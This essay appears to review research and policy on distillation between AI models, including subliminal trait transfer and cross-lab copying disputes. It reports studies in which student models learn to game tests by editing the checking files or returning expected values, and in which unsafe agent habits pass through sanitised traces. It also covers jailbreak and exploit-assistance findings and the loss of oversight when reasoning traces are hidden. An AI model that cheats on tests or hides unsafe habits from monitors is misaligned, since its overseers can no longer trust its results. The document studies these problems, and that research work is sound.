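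Cloud and colleagues' theorem generalises this. Let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on some text respond to each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and trains to match the teacher on that text moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of that movement with the teacher's own change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The argument requires small steps and a shared starting point. In the invented model, if the student's liking for wolves were −a, the same lesson would make it like them less. The theorem also doesn't say how much of a particular trait will transfer.

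When a student trains on real text, hidden traits may pass through only a few tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an earlier study traced most of the transfer to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss mostly removed the transfer.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the best number of added weights differed between animals. They found no transfer for dolphins, and none at all when they trained every weight in the model. The wolf preference depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model who it is. When the prompt called the model Qwen in training but ChatGPT in testing, the model answered "wolf" only 19.9% of the time. When the prompt called it ChatGPT both times, this rose to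 97.9% in the best setting.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after training every weight of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. LoRA evidently isn't always necessary, though training settings do matter.

### Transfer between model families

If a shared starting model were strictly necessary, a student could acquire hidden traits only from teachers built on the same model as itself. Several results from 2026 fit that rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether number lists could pass on preferences for cats, dogs and tigers, and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers named tigers 2.6% of the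 time, down from 8.4% before training.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.6-35B that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy, wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on the same model and trained on these answers became better at counting letters, though it remained far less accurate than its teacher. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. Direct training raised the Nemotron model's score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

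Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects over a much larger number of runs. Their students trained on filtered numbers from animal-loving teachers, and their control students on numbers from unaltered models. The table shows how often a student's preference was higher than that of every control, and the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal in those cases:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
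|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared weights therefore make a large difference but aren't necessary for transfer. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo is usually tiny, but it happens too often to be chance. In total, 774 runs exceeded every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 229. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's ordinary language ability.

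How often the teacher picks each number may explain some of this transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies of its first choices. In Pythia models with the same starting point, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, although the new lists had no meaningful order. In OLMo models, it preserved only 5% to 36%.

Preferences passed between different models more easily in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text the student wrote. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some pairs from different families. In 13 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher made from its own base model.

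This matters because on-policy distillation is now common. The transfer is less mysterious than the name "subliminal" suggests, because training on the teacher's probabilities can raise the student's probability for "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. In a version that used only the teacher's top ten tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer, and almost none remained between Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-410M.

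Ordinary prose may also carry more of a teacher's traits than lists of numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. A filter that deletes the word "bear" can still leave many references to forests and honey. Long reasoning traces resemble prose more than they resemble lists of numbers, so the failure to pass traits through numbers is weak evidence that a teacher's traces can't influence a student from another family.

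### Cheating in the traces

A teacher model's bad behaviour can also be visible. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model gets a Countdown puzzle in one Python file and the code that tests its answer in another. It can solve the puzzle or edit either file so that the test passes. A program can check the arithmetic exactly, so the researchers know which attempts involved cheating.

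Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini, including summaries of its reasoning. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They then applied a common filter, keeping the 15,599 attempts that passed the test. That filter can't remove cheating that passes the test, and about 1.2% of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

Straight after imitation, the students almost never cheated. The difference appeared during reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. When it was trained by imitation first, it learned to cheat within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and by the end it cheated on 96.3% of problems. Evaluating the students right after imitation missed this effect, as it did with reasoning skills.

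Not every student was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B kept to honest solutions throughout, and several smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. At least one of these smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B, eventually cheated about 80% of the time when given a higher dose of cheats (5% of a set of 2,000 examples). Two of the eight models in the study learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, without imitation.

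The behaviour also appeared outside the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models programming problems from HumanEval, along with a few of the tests, and used a monitor to find solutions that just returned the expected values. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did this rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The monitor's judgements agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise is too large to dismiss. Returning expected values is a different trick from editing the test file, which suggests that the model had learned a more general tendency to exploit tests.

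When the researchers filtered out all the cheating examples before imitation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated in reinforcement learning and correctly solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried. A penalty for cheating during reinforcement learning also helped, but telling the model not to touch the tests made it much worse at solving the puzzles. The filter checked the solution itself, so it would also catch a cheat that the trace didn't mention.

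Deleting visible bad behaviour from a teacher's records may not always stop it from passing to the student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), tool-using students picked up unsafe habits even from sanitised records. The teacher's plans were unusually short, at about 9 to 14 words compared with 65 for the base model, but this can't explain the transfer, because control teachers wrote the same way and their students stayed close to normal on tasks with several turns. The actions left in the records were, if anything, less consequential than the base model's, so copying them should have made the students more cautious.

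The researchers couldn't find what passed on the habit. They suggest that it may not be in the text at all, because training moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviours that the text never shows. If so, a clean set of traces from an unsafe teacher would be riskiest for a student built on the same base model. In the Countdown experiment, o4-mini and the Qwen students came from different companies, which may partly explain why removing the visible cheats was enough.

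## What spreads between laboratories

The Qwen model that learned to cheat from OpenAI's o4-mini shows that a bad habit can pass from one company's model to another's through ordinary training data. Good habits can spread the same way if the data contain them, but a laboratory that wants to copy the abilities of another laboratory's model has little reason to collect examples of that model refusing requests.

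### The channels

Laboratories learn from each other through their models' text, and also through the weights and documents they publish. Each channel can carry different things:

| Channel | Abilities | Safety properties |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Everything the model can do | Whatever training put into the weights, until someone trains it away |
| Full traces | Reasoning behaviours and the skills they use | Refusals and reasoning about rules, if the traces include them |
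| Answers and summaries | Many of the same skills, usually less well | Refusals, but little of the judgement behind them |
| Published methods | A way to build an ability, given enough computing power | A way to train safe behaviour, if the second laboratory uses it |
| Published behaviour specifications | Almost none | Rules for a model to learn |

Open weights transfer the most behaviour between laboratories. Anyone who downloads R1 gets its refusals as well as its mathematical ability. Companies also run filters around their models, but the weights don't include these. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

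Full traces can carry both good and bad dispositions. In the STAR-1 experiment, R1's traces about safety policies made its students much safer. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) reports a bad habit spreading in the same way. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to favour gambles, sometimes rationalised its choices. Students that imitated its responses began to rationalise too, including students from the Gemma and Llama families. This could happen even when the training dilemmas had no forbidden answer. Hidden traits usually need a shared starting model to spread well, but rationalising is visible in the text, which probably explains why it crossed between families.

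Answers alone are less dependable. They carried refusals to the early copies of ChatGPT but made o1-mini's students less safe.

Published methods and specifications take more work for a second laboratory to use. Wang and colleagues, for example, wrote their own policies to apply OpenAI's deliberative alignment to models distilled from R1. A specification describes the intended behaviour, but the developer still has to turn it into traces or rewards.

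These channels can also form a chain. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can freely train on that developer's models. If the first copy no longer refuses something the original refused, the next copy can't learn that refusal from the first copy's traces.

### Full traces and summaries compared

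Companies typically hide the full traces of their reasoning models. OpenAI shows users only summaries, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on how much more a student model learns from full traces than from summaries.

The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on its full traces. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The tests covered cyber ability and included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in programs such as those used in browsers.

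日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives the scores. The budget is a weighted count of the tokens that a student could use for its reasoning.

| Test | Stage | Budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After imitation | Largest | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After imitation | Largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
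| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |

At the largest budget, full traces gave better results on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of ability. It also argues that a large collection of full traces can teach skills beyond the original tasks, even when those tasks were permitted. The results support this concern, since the teacher did defensive work and its student got better at exploiting flaws.

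Training on summaries still taught the student a good deal, or prepared it well for reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, its score was 73% of the other student's on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Its SEC-bench Pro score rose 29 points from almost zero during reinforcement learning, and the gap between the students shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8. On ExploitBench, the gap grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. Comparing both with a third student, given the same reinforcement learning but no imitation training, would show how much of these final scores came from the teacher.

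The reversal at the small budget may happen because a student that has learned to write long traces runs out of tokens before it finishes, while one trained on summaries reaches an answer sooner. If so, the value of full traces depends on how much computing power the copier can use each time it runs the student.

The result comes from one starting model and from tests run by OpenAI, which already hides its models' traces. OpenAI plans to repeat the test with other students and training procedures. Javaheri and colleagues found that approximate reconstructions of hidden traces, followed by reinforcement learning, can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full originals. Both results concern ability, so neither shows which kind of trace better preserves a teacher's refusals.

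### The claim that safeguards stay behind

American companies use the term "adversarial distillation" for training on their models' outputs without permission. Their main safety argument against it is that it transfers dangerous abilities without the original model's protections.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), said that models built this way were "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks. On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, said in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that copied models could keep strong coding abilities but little or none of their teachers' safety training.

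In October, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had released copied models "without proportionally robust safeguards". Its example was Zhipu, also called Z.ai, which it accused of copying the cyber abilities of leading American models. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, identifies the model Zhipu was developing as GLM-5.3.

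The two versions need different evidence. The February version is a prediction about how training on a teacher model's outputs affects a student model. The October version is about what companies released, and it could be true of a model that copied nothing.

US agencies focused on ability and cost. The NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development and said it had shortened development times and cut training costs.

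The weak refusals of the models distilled from R1 support the February version. But DeepSeek distilled those models itself, and it allows others to distill R1 too. Refusals weaken because of what the training data leave out, whether or not the teacher model's owner permitted the distillation.

"Retain" is also slightly misleading, because most of R1's students had no safeguards to begin with. And training on traces cannot transfer the filters that a company runs outside its model.

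A developer can deliberately copy a particular behaviour from another developer's model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored topics. A developer could also collect a model's refusals of bioweapons requests to teach its own model to refuse them.

### Replies, doubts and interests

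DeepSeek had already answered part of the accusation in *DeepSeek-R1*, saying that it hadn't deliberately added the OpenAI answers found in its pretraining data. This doesn't establish where later training data came from.

The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of the models they list as sources, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025, though DeepSeek may have used them for later models.

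OpenAI has blamed people linked to Moonshot for part of a campaign that it disrupted in September 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company did not offer hard evidence for this. Anthropic described the kinds of account data behind its February accusations and said it had high confidence in them, but outsiders don't have the data to check them.

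Even if every accusation is right, the effect on the accused companies' models is hard to measure. CNAS, which considers the copying a serious threat, says that a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders have neither the data nor the starting models, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which one would expect if they had copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but also if their developers had put limited resources into the most useful skills.

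CNAS relies on indirect evidence instead. It argues that competitive companies wouldn't put so much effort into copying if it didn't help, and quotes a researcher at Fudan University who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This evidence makes it likely that copying helps, but doesn't show how much.

The volume of data is a poor guide. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this would exceed R1's fine-tuning data, estimated at 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be 8 to 21 times as much. The three companies' shares also weren't equal. Anthropic attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. At the average length implied by Lambert's estimate, DeepSeek's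 exchanges would total 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

Even a small number of exchanges can matter, because about a thousand good reasoning traces greatly improved the student models in the s1 and LIMO experiments. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers in some of its exchanges, and grades can guide reinforcement learning without giving the student any text to imitate.

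Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions. This is sensible, since a model can have dangerous abilities without having copied them. If most of a model's ability came from its developer's own reinforcement learning, hiding American models' reasoning traces would do little to reduce the risk.

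The companies making the claim also have money at stake. They sell access to the models they accuse others of copying, and CNAS says their business depends on staying ahead of competitors. Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips. OpenAI supports tighter chip controls and a law that would let the US government punish foreign companies for extracting abilities. New terms forbidding customers to use its models' outputs to build rival models took effect on the day it published its experiment. These interests don't make the safety argument wrong, but they make independent tests more valuable.

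### What tests of the accused companies' models found

The main public tests come from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI doesn't compete with the Chinese developers, but the Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate their models and assess the state of international competition.

CAISI has repeatedly found Chinese models less capable than the best American ones. It ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, ahead of other Chinese models but behind the American leaders. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months when CAISI tested it in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The model did best in mathematics, natural science and software engineering. Models learn these subjects well from traces, but a program can also check answers most easily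 in these subjects during reinforcement learning.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, came closer. CAISI judged it similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed". The model would help develop exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. But it appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

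Kimi K3 is stronger evidence for the companies' claim. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of K3. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, reports that K3's safeguards failed to stop it from assisting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot also released the weights, so people can run K3 without any filters that Moonshot might add to its own service.

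K3 was much less capable than the leading American models, though. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for those models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target system in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none. If K3 did learn from Fable 5, it acquired only part of what the best American models can do in this area, possibly because a teacher model that refuses to write exploits gives its students fewer of them to imitate. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of OpenAI's students, because the testing conditions may differ.

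The test is also weak evidence of how K3's safeguards compare with American ones in ordinary use, because CAISI tested the closed American models without the outer safeguards that the public versions have. It switched them off to measure the models' full ability.

The UK institute found a similar limit in open-weight models more generally, which are further behind on broader cyber tasks than on narrow ones (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the results as a sign that open models generalise less well. The institute still warns that defenders have only a short time before today's best cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards.

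Newer models may already have closed some of this gap. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploit code. That is consistent with Anthropic's accusation about GLM-5.3, but the improvement could have other causes.

These tests give fair support to the October version of the claim, at least for cyberattacks, because K3 and GLM-5.2 both offered substantial help with offensive work. The tests don't show that copying caused the weakness.

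### Safety training at home

A finished model reflects both what its developer copied and what the developer did afterwards. A company can copy a teacher model's programming skill and then train its own refusals, or it can build the same skill independently and skip safety training. Someone who tests only the finished models can't tell which happened.

The agencies accuse Z.ai of the same practice as the other five companies, yet its model, GLM-5.2, resisted jailbreaks better than some of theirs. Z.ai may have done more safety training, or the model may have picked up refusals from American teacher models. GLM-5.2 also helps with exploits, which could be because the traces it was trained on contained no refusals, or because Z.ai chose not to train it to refuse such requests.

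The STAR-1 experiment needed only a thousand examples, which suggests that a developer's own choices matter a great deal. A large company can easily afford that much training, though robust protection against determined attackers would take more. If a developer releases a copied model that still complies with plainly harmful requests, the developer has chosen not to fix the problem or hasn't made it a priority.

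To isolate the effect of copying, researchers could train two students from the same base model, one on a safe teacher's traces and the other on traces of similar quality from a less safe teacher. They could then test both before and after identical safety training. This is affordable with small open models, unlike the full-scale comparison that CNAS describes.

Large differences also appear where foreign copying can't be the explanation. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

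| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between Google's two models is 54.8 points, far wider than the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has full access to its own traces, weights, methods and rules, yet its two models still have different habits. They come from different generations and probably differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. But since two models from one company can differ this much, a safety gap between an American and a Chinese model is weak evidence that copying caused the gap. Cheating on tasks is also separate from refusing harmful requests, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

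### The price of hidden traces

Hiding traces makes them harder to copy, but it also keeps them from users and outside researchers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users who let AI agents work on their own need the traces they pay for. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Without the trace, the agent may do more damage before anyone notices.

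The developer can still monitor the hidden text, but oversight depends more on what the company chooses to look for and disclose. Outsiders know that a penalty affected the written reasoning in Google's training run because Google reported it. A summary is a poor substitute for the full text, since it can omit the one sentence in which a model mentions a shortcut.

Safety research would also lose material. Young could run the hint test on 12 models because their traces were open, and Wang and colleagues built STAR-1 from R1's reasoning about safety policies. If only the weaker models have open traces, researchers will learn less about the most capable ones, and developers will have fewer good examples of safety reasoning to copy.

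Hiding reasoning traces might make copied models less safe. A company that can't get full traces can still train on answers, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that summaries preserve much of the benefit for ability. Safety training seems to depend more on the reasoning, since R1's students learned less from STAR-1 without it. Withholding safety reasoning could therefore leave a copied model with most of its skill but weaker judgement. This matters only for copiers who would have used the safety traces, and many may not.

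Some defences affect legitimate users too. In GPT-6.2, if a developer changes an earlier part of a conversation, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. According to 日本時事新聞, this can raise costs, lengthen waits and sometimes worsen answers. Anthropic says its filters wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, while OpenAI's document includes no figure.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. A safety researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts could look much like a copier. If a company altered the answers without telling the researcher, the study would be based on answers that ordinary users don't get.

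The case for hiding reasoning traces is strongest in cyber and biological work, where a small gain in a copied model's ability could do serious harm. In OpenAI's own results, hiding full traces lowered the copied model's scores by about 8 to 10 points on two cyber tests at the largest budget. That reduction is worthwhile, but it is a weak reason to hide a model's reasoning about ordinary tasks from everyone. Companies could give vetted researchers access to full traces and publish selected safety traces that contain no dangerous skills. Both would preserve some outside oversight without publishing the traces that teach the most about attacking software.
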